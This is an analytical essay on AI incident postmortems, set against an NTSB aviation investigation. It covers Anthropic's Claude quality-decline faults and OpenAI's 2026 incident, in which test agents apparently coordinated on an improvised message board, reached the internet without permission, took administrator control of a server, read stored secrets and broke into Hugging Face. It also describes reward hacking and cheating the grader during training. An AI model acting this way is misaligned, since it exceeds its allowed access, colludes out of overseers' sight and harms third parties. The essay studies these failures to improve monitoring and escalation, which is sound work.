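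The NTSB also looked at whether people had felt safe to speak up, and the evidence is mixed. Controllers filed 520 voluntary reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023, and told investigators they were comfortable doing so. But a former quality-control specialist at the tower said that management often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad," and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. She contacted the NTSB only after she retired. At the public hearing, the board separated FAA managers from their subordinates because it worried that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. Homendy adds that the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over information it had agreed to provide.

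After the crash, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers. The board thought this conflicted with the "non-punitive" safety culture that a senior FAA official had described under oath. It concluded that the management of the FAA's air traffic organization had not fostered a just culture. The confidential reporting program seems to have worked better than the wider workplace did.

The board's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review its routes and data, and its failure to act on recommendations. It then turns to the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army. This sounds a lot like blame, despite Annex 13's requirements, but the NTSB cannot discipline anyone, and section 1154(b) keeps its conclusions out of damages trials. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River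 in Washington* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations from the investigation. One is for a public database of close encounters, with an objective definition of what counts as too close. Another is for the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near miss promptly, while the data still exist.

On March 11, 2025, before issuing its final report, the board urgently recommended closing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts. The tower's controllers had first proposed moving it about 12 years earlier.

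## Recognizing that a model's behavior has gone wrong

The NTSB could count close encounters near Reagan National because radar records how far apart two aircraft are. Developers have no comparable instrument for measuring whether a chatbot's answers have become worse, so they have to infer it from test scores and complaints. Both are noisy, so a behavior failure can last for weeks before anyone is sure it exists.

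Ordinary outages are much easier to notice because software can count failed requests and set off an alarm without anyone reading an answer. On June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to several of Anthropic's Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC. According to the company's status page entry, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later and stopped the errors within about two hours.

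Triggers based on downtime and error rates miss behavior failures, because a request that returns a subtly broken program counts as successful, just like one that returns a correct program. Outputs also vary from run to run, because each fragment of text is generated partly at random. The same question can get a good answer once and a poor one later even if nothing has changed, so one bad answer is very little evidence of a fault.

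Complaints are hard to interpret too, because they follow almost every release. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions one innocent explanation, which is that people get used to a model that first seemed magical and start to notice its flaws. In autumn 2025, many users thought that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse around the launch of a new model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), by Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux, reports that a team of engineers then investigated full time for a week. They found several small faults, but no large one that would explain a steady decline.

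Users made the same complaint about GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Sottiaux replied that "systems are healthy" and that his team was investigating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), praised the team for taking such reports seriously even when it turns out that users have grown used to the model's abilities and want more. The next day, according to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI had fixed two problems that could explain the decline. The users were therefore probably right, even though the servers had been healthy.

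### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 17, 2025) explains why Claude gave worse answers in August and early September. Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

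One was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens, or fragments of text, at once. From August 5, some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. These were about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

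These percentages understate what some people experienced because the routing was "sticky": if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The misrouted share was lower for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the error began, and the correction reached the last platform on September 18.

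The next fault corrupted the text itself. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips, and the software occasionally gave a high probability to text fragments that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program an obvious syntax error. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had this problem until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

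The last and most complicated fault came from an attempted repair to the software that chooses each token. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on TPUs this software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers installed a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and, believing they had fixed the cause, took out the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results.

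The bug was very hard to diagnose because its appearance could depend on which operations ran just before it or whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after seeing user reports consistent with the fault. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could never reproduce the fault in that model. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of choosing tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

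The company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had its engineers try the models by hand, and released new software to a small group of users first. These checks might have caught the problems, but the evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty line, see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test, so its score stays the same while the user waits longer.

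Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects users but keeps engineers from examining the exchanges they need to reproduce a bug, according to the postmortem passage that Willison quotes. The reports that did arrive were contradictory because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints against recent changes. That gap was probably the easiest to close, since doing so takes little more than a log of changes next to a graph of complaints.

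Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for tracing users' reports.

### How small a decline an evaluation can detect

An evaluation could miss the routing error for more than three weeks because misrouting a small share of requests barely lowers the average success rate. Suppose a model completes 90% of coding tasks when requests are routed correctly and 60% when they go to the wrong server. (These rates are invented, since Anthropic published none.) If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average success rate falls by 0.24 points (0.8% of the 30-point difference), to 89.76%. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 4.8 points, to 85.2%.

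To detect the decline, engineers might compare one group of tasks from before the change with another from after it. The usual formula for the number of tasks needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline from p₁ to p₂. With 0.8% of requests affected, p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.8976, and n is roughly 250,000. With 16% affected, p₂ is 0.852 and n is roughly 740. This 20-fold rise in the share of affected requests cuts the number of tasks needed by a factor of more than 300, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

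A routine check would rarely include 250,000 coding tasks per group, but it could feasibly include 740. So under these assumptions, a well-run evaluation on live servers would probably have missed the error before August 29 and caught it soon afterward.

The same formula helps explain why some users noticed first. Someone stuck on the wrong server sees the success rate fall from 90% to 60%, not to 89.76%, and a drop that large takes only about 29 tasks per group to detect (the formula is rough for numbers this small). Engineers can look for these larger drops by testing each group of servers separately instead of averaging over all of them. But it is hard to know how to divide the traffic, because the fault might depend on the chip, the route, the software version or the conversation length. Each extra comparison can also produce a false alarm, and twenty comparisons at the 5% level produce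 one on average when nothing is wrong.

The formula also assumes that each group contains different tasks. Running the same tasks before and after a change removes some of the variation and reduces the number needed. No number of runs will reveal a fault that occurs only in situations the tasks don't include. One of Anthropic's problems the following spring was a fault of this kind.

### Three product changes at Anthropic in 2026

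Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) covers a second round of complaints. This time the models' weights and the serving systems were sound, and developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no decline. The problems came from three changes to Claude Code and two related products.

Claude reasons in writing before it acts, and an "effort" setting controls how much it reasons. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff."

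The next change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which reduces the processing needed to continue them. It drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session means processing the whole conversation again. To reduce that work, engineers decided to clear the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. But the code cleared it again on every later turn of the session. The model had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also made the cache ineffective, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

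This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from the engineers who tried to reproduce it, and one of these suppressed the bug in most sessions even when they tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026), a heavy user, reports doing most of his work in them.

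The remaining change was one instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which writes at greater length than its predecessor, and told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the instruction on April 16. During the investigation, engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 tasks per group, so a smaller set of tests could easily have missed the drop.

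InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew one. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise," which is not in the withdrawn instruction, so the user's account and Anthropic's may both be right.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the Claude Code prompt, and to make releases more gradual when a change might reduce intelligence.

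### Triggers for behavior failures

Google would require a postmortem for both episodes because its triggers include monitoring failures, but that rule applies only once somebody knows there is a problem. An AI developer also needs triggers for opening an investigation. These can come from four main sources, all of which failed in some way in these cases.

User reports did the most to expose these faults. In the 2026 postmortem, Anthropic credits the people who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with making it possible to find and fix the faults. Users try things that no tester thinks of. But their reports are often vague, and people who run the model in automated jobs may not notice a problem for some time. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ said that in automated pipelines, drops in quality are "silent until 3 tasks downstream."

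Reports are much more useful when they include technical details. During the 2025 Codex investigation, OpenAI changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They traced complaints about answers that switched language mid-sentence to a bug that Tibo estimates affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, almost certainly too few to show up in an average score.

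Another source is repeated evaluation on live systems, which tests the whole route that a user's request takes. This can catch a routing error that a test on a separate server would miss. However, detecting small effects takes huge samples, and a test that always starts a new session will never trigger a bug that occurs only in old ones. OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of hardware it used for Codex and withdrew some older machines after finding slight problems with them. It also tested different versions of the program and two months of changes to the prompt. The investigation still appears to have missed a fault in how Codex started up. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, the fault shipped on October 1, 2025, weeks before the investigation. johnzfitch reported it, with a way to reproduce it, in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it that month.

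Transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did, could reveal changes in behavior that scores hide. A monitoring program might count how often the model repeats a failed command or how often users correct it. The best example is an analysis by a customer, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. She examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from reading files first toward editing them sooner, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

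Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on April 6, evidently to this analysis. He pointed out that a February interface change had stopped the program from storing the model's reasoning in local transcripts, so its absence there did not mean that the model had reasoned less. This is a fair objection to the measure of reasoning, but a much weaker one to the finding about reading and editing, which doesn't depend on the reasoning text.

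A developer that monitors transcripts itself can avoid this gap in the logs, but it has to reconcile the monitoring with users' privacy. Its staff can also miss the alerts, as happened at OpenAI.

Reports from staff avoid the privacy problem because employees can share their own sessions, and they can usually describe a fault precisely. But employees need to use the same product as customers. Many of Anthropic's employees instead used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. In October 2025, OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup until it had resolved the Codex complaints. Six months later, Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use the public version.

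Any one source can look normal during a real failure, so waiting for proof from one would be a mistake. OpenAI opened the Codex investigation because complaints kept increasing and the team could not explain them, even though neither its own use nor its main product statistics gave clear evidence of a problem. An unexplained rise in complaints is a good reason to investigate, though it should probably have a numerical threshold, such as complaints about one symptom doubling within a week. Some investigations will be false alarms, but a week of engineers' time is a small loss compared with a month of bad answers.

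### How the two postmortems compare with older practice

Both of Anthropic's timelines give the dates when each fault began and ended but much less detail about the time between, which Google's engineers find most useful. The 2025 account dates the start of the investigation only to late August, and it gives both August 25 and August 26 for the release that exposed the token-selection bug. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status-page record of the same incident, adds some details about the response. On September 9 the company told users that it had found and fixed two faults, and three days later it said it had identified the causes and expected to publish a postmortem.

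More seriously, the 2026 account omits what Anthropic told customers while the faults were active. Cherny's April 6 reply mostly explained settings and did not mention the caching bug, which Anthropic fixed four days later. He may not have known about it yet. But when Axios asked about the complaints for an article published on April 16, Anthropic referred it to a March 6 post about changing the effort setting. By the time the article appeared, the company had restored the old default and fixed the caching bug.

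*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by early statements implying that they were largely to blame. Anthropic replied that it had documented the technical causes in full. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted by LeadDev, noted that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change. Aviation investigators would treat communication during those weeks as part of the event, just as the NTSB traced what happened to the controllers' warnings about Route 4.

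The technical account may also be incomplete. The analysis that Cherny answered estimated that reasoning depth had fallen 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem. Besides the missing transcripts, Cherny mentioned a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to think. The postmortem doesn't discuss that change, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic ruled it out as a cause.

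Both accounts are unusually candid about gaps in detection. In 2025 Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had missed the significance of a change made on the day complaints surged. In 2026 it listed the checks that the caching bug had passed. Other developers can use these details to improve their tests.

Anthropic's statements about motive are less convincing. The 2026 postmortem says Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models, but also describes how the company chose a default that its own tests had rated slightly less intelligent. Anthropic had reasons for the choice and announced it inside the product, but a customer could still reasonably call it an intentional reduction in quality. Some users suspected that Anthropic was trying to save computing power, and the postmortem does not rule this out. Its summary says Anthropic cleared old reasoning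 to reduce delays, while the detailed section emphasizes the cost to users of resuming a session. Neither document contains data that would let an outsider check Anthropic's motives.

The impact estimates are also weak. Anthropic gave the share of requests affected for only one of the six faults, the routing error, and never estimated how much worse the answers were on real work. Outsiders produced their own figures instead. The head of the security firm TrustedSec, for example, told *Forbes* that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That is much larger than the 3% drop Anthropic measured for the prompt instruction alone, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Following Google's rule that an informed estimate is better than none would have helped Anthropic.

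Both accounts avoid blaming staff. They don't name anyone who wrote the faulty code, and the 2025 postmortem names individuals only to credit its author and other contributors. They also explain why decisions made sense at the time. In the case of the token-selection bug, Anthropic explains that engineers removed a safeguard because they thought they had fixed the problem it was there to prevent. The one prominent apology came from Todd Underwood, the head of reliability, who wrote on LinkedIn that he was "very sorry for the problems," according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). These sources don't show how managers treated the engineers in private.

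All six faults in Anthropic's two investigations were in code or configuration, which was a large advantage because engineers can compare two versions, reverse a change and see whether the symptoms stop. Even then, there was one fault that Anthropic never reproduced in Sonnet 4. Behavior that comes from training is harder to trace and undo. OpenAI found some behavior of this kind in its Codex investigation. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could cause trouble if interrupted halfway. OpenAI planned some stopgaps to limit risky sequences of edits but left the full correction to future models.

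## Escalating warnings and stopping a run: OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Anthropic needed weeks to establish that anything was wrong with Claude. By contrast, OpenAI staff noticed alarming behavior more than once in the summer of 2026, but they either let it continue or did not get the news to colleagues who needed it. In July, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

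Escalation means passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it. Most of what outsiders know about escalation at OpenAI comes from two documents the company published on August 26, 2026: a technical report that reconstructs the incident and a summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

### Who knew what, from late May to July 21

The models were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They worked as agents, using tools to pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But in May, while OpenAI was training several new research models, agents had begun leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software, creating what OpenAI calls an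 improvised message board.

Around May 26, about two weeks after the first message, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it concluded, whom it told, or whether it had the power to halt a run. The observation evidently was not shared widely, because the leaders who handled the next serious incident had not heard of the message board.

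On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network via the same server. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, but OpenAI doesn't give the role of the person who received the advice or could have overruled it. The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded the server late on July 4.

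The next alert came on July 5. Responders opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and reported a flaw to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations did not resume until July 7, so the leaders of this response were in a good position to keep the tests shut down. But according to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders.

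The repair wiped the message board but did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the main research model while the board was in use, and believes this training made such improvised communication more likely. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon. Before the restart, someone who knew about the earlier messages might have asked whether the agents would communicate this way again. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

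The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the attack, and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

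The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when OpenAI's security tool flagged an unusual use of credentials. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

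On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." This was true of July 19, but the statement did not mention the observation in May or the alert in June. The company may not have connected these events yet, and it described its findings as preliminary. It was right to publish early, but a reader in July would have concluded that OpenAI caught the problem at the first opportunity.

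OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than the test. It had blocked ExploitGym throughout the company by July 20, and on July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. Six days later, it found and shut down another checkpoint from that family that was still in light use. Responders can't fully use their authority to stop a model unless they have a complete list of where it is running.

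The people at OpenAI who knew about the message board let the agents continue, and the people who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers this "by far the biggest and most alarming" of OpenAI's failures. Before the August report, he and some other outsiders had assumed that OpenAI's leaders knew about the board and restarted the tests anyway, a view he revised in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. As with the near misses at Reagan National, the people at OpenAI who received a warning judged it by too narrow a standard.

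### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior partly to reward hacking that training had strengthened. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, the instructions required a social media post to show a particular time, but the agent's interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and was also rewarded. After the incident, OpenAI searched old training records and found that this kind of probing had become more frequent over the course of a training run that contributed to the main research model.

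The next cause is tasks with no known solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of time spent, because agents keep working on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find and use the board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, which fits either explanation.

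OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events." The combination may have been unusual, but the rest of OpenAI's account indicates that most of the contributing factors were routine. The notes in May began with tasks that were accidentally impossible because they depended on files the agents could not reach, and OpenAI concedes that it is hard to ensure every task is solvable when training at this scale. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection, and adds that developers deliberately train models to be persistent.

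In August, OpenAI also revised part of its explanation of the models' motive. It had written in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. It now reported that most of the agents already had an answer, obtained by cheating, and kept going because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Investigators often revise a first explanation, and OpenAI had warned in July that its account might change.

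The missing monitors are the cause most relevant to escalation. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning and actions and flagged signs of cheating or deception. They covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The decision to switch off other safeguards is easier to understand, because a filter that blocks hacking would have lowered the score OpenAI wanted to measure. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not have affected the score, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it left these tests unmonitored, beyond noting that its monitoring had focused on coding.

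Two employees had apparently warned about a gap of this kind. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that they emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new protections followed. The Times saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous, and the story does not show whether they had ExploitGym in mind. If the account is accurate, pressure to meet release dates was probably a contributing cause. OpenAI's report does not discuss this pressure.

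*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes a company spokesman's response that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. It also cites employees who said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. This suggests where a warning needed to go, but does not show who had authority over a particular run on June 27.

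OpenAI writes in the accompanying post, but not in the report, that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings "also contributed to this incident." Security analysts emphasized this cause more than OpenAI did, as in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

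OpenAI claims that if the monitoring system it had by late August had been running in July, the system would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible because the agents were explicit about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized." OpenAI found that the models were open in their written reasoning even about trying to deceive the software that graded them. A monitor that could read such passages would have had a good chance of flagging some of them.

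But the test was not fair. OpenAI writes that it improved the monitors' recall (the share of real cases they catch) for the types of behavior in this incident "using the hindsight of our investigation." It then reported how well they detected the same incident. The result shows that the monitors can detect this attack now that OpenAI knows what it looked like. It is much weaker evidence that the July version would have detected it, or that the current version would detect a different attack.

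OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for this test. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught the incident too, but it would have been useless. Suppose OpenAI checks a million runs a week and the monitor wrongly pages staff for one in 10,000. (These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did review millions of past runs after the incident.) Staff would get about 14 false pages a day and might start ignoring them. Making a monitor more sensitive usually adds false alarms, so its detection rate and false alarm rate mean little unless a developer reports them together.

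A page "more than a day" before the leak could also have come late. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 on July 11, just over three days later. If the page had arrived 25 hours before that leak, the agents would already have been on the internet for about two days. OpenAI doesn't say which event would have triggered the page, so it might have come sooner.

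The biggest weakness of the claim is that OpenAI had already received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach. The people who investigated it correctly identified what the agents were doing, but decided that the run could continue. Another page on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if the person who received it had made a different decision.

A better test would use incidents that the monitors' developers had not studied. OpenAI could freeze the monitoring system, run it on records of other misbehavior mixed with ordinary work, and publish the share of incidents it caught and the number of false pages. It could also run unannounced drills to measure how long staff take to pause a run after a page, since even if the page is sent quickly, a five-hour response would give agents plenty of time to continue misbehaving.

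### How the report compares with the older norms

By some standards the report is a good postmortem. OpenAI published it 36 days after disclosing the incident. It describes the extent of the damage to Hugging Face, including that agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also admits to missed warnings that outsiders might never have discovered. The report doesn't name any employee in connection with a mistake.

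OpenAI's account is much weaker at explaining why a decision made sense to the people who made it, which Allspaw considered essential. OpenAI gives the June 27 decision one sentence. It doesn't say what the on-call staff thought the alert meant, what instructions they had, or whether anyone mentioned the observation from May. Leaving out names protects people from blame, but OpenAI also left out the reasoning that would help other companies avoid the same decision.

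Several explanations seem possible. ExploitGym asks models to hack, so a responder could easily have taken signs of hacking as evidence that the test was working. The on-call staff may have looked for an outside attacker and been relieved to find only OpenAI's own agents. They may have believed that the network's outer defenses would hold, or have known that executives wanted the tests finished quickly. OpenAI's remark that agents' behavior does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incidents gives some support to the idea that the staff misclassified the problem, but OpenAI doesn't connect the remark with June 27. It also doesn't say how many similar alerts the staff had seen turn out to be harmless, so it is difficult to judge how unusual the June alert looked at the time.

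Reason's substitution test, which is to consider whether a peer would have done the same, gives some grounds for not blaming the on-call staff. Another team had already seen agents using the board and reaching the internet, and as far as OpenAI reports, that team did not get the activity stopped either. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different information. But when separate teams see something alarming and carry on, the company's rules and expectations are a more likely explanation than one person's carelessness.

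The timeline has the same gap. OpenAI ends the report with a table of nearly 70 key technical events, many timed to the minute, but only about five concern the company's own detection or response. The table omits the observation in May, the June 27 alert and the July 7 restart, although the main text mentions all three. A reader can work out from the table that the agents took about 16 hours on July 8 to get from the internet to a new message board, but not how long anyone at OpenAI spent on June 27 considering whether to stop them.

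The two documents also describe the missed warnings differently. In the report, OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the post, published the same day, it writes that they "should have." Mowshowitz noticed the change and was alarmed by the weaker version. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which quotes the "could" sentence, calls OpenAI's assessment of itself "careful."

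"Could have" means only that the information existed, while "should have" means that a person or a rule fell short. Legal caution may explain the report's wording, since OpenAI's lawyers took part in the response and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, but there is no direct evidence of this. A good facilitator would accept neither sentence, because both compare what people did with what the outcome later showed. A blameless investigator would next try to find out why the signals seemed unimportant in May and June.

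Mowshowitz complains that the report has almost no verbatim reasoning from the models "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either." The post does quote the models at length. The quotes show an agent worrying that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, waiting, and then continuing after another agent posted "GO." OpenAI published nothing similar about its staff, so the public knows more about why an agent continued than about why the on-call responders let it. Publishing employees' reasoning raises privacy and legal concerns that publishing agents' transcripts doesn't, but a company can describe what "the responder on duty" believed without identifying anyone.

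*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying." One limit is that the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, covered only July 7 to 13, so it left out the decisions made in May, June and early July.

OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, including the practices that had shaped its response to the early signals. It doesn't appear to have published that review by early December 2026. On September 16, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose unwanted behavior, along with six reports on other cases. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's broad overview of its safeguards from November 18, has a section on incident response. Both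 documents may contain some of the review's conclusions, but they describe general procedures and don't explain what happened on June 27, including the most instructive human decision in the incident.

### The new rules for pausing a run

OpenAI's plan of action includes a protocol for misaligned behavior, meaning model actions its developers did not intend. The company was still developing much of it in August. It will define severity levels, the behaviors that require escalation, and how staff must respond at each level. The behaviors OpenAI lists include trying to get around a boundary, coordinating without permission across agents or runs, and defeating another company's security controls. Agents had done at least the first two by the end of May.

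OpenAI's protocol will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the authority to make decisions such as pausing or ending a run, isolating a system, notifying outsiders and approving a restart. In this incident, the restart mattered as much as the earlier failure to stop the run. Requiring one accountable person to approve a restart would help only if that person had to consult everyone who had investigated the agents' behavior, including people outside the security team.

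OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people have the authority to end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. Even if staff meet both 30-minute targets, up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause. OpenAI is also working on software that will end an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants the most serious problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

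On June 27, the responders knew the alert was real, but the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run stops unless the staff can show that there is nothing to worry about. This also makes the responder's job easier in one respect, since a tired engineer at night only has to decide whether the alert is real, and doesn't have to predict whether agents exchanging messages will lead to a disaster.

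However, the 30-minute limit might not have applied to the June alert. OpenAI describes the limit as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, and the alert came from a conventional security tool. The severity levels are also meant to cover security signals, so OpenAI may intend the same limit for both, but it does not say so. The observation in late May came from people. OpenAI promises in the protocol that employees' reports will get proper attention, but it sets no deadline. A simple improvement would be to apply the 30-minute limit to every severe warning, whatever its source.

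The rule might have limited the damage on July 19, since a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before agents began reading the stored secrets. But the alert concerned credentials, and responders had to identify the responsible evaluation before they could stop it. So the faster shutdown OpenAI wants depends on tools it was still building in August to find and halt runs by type of work, agent or test.

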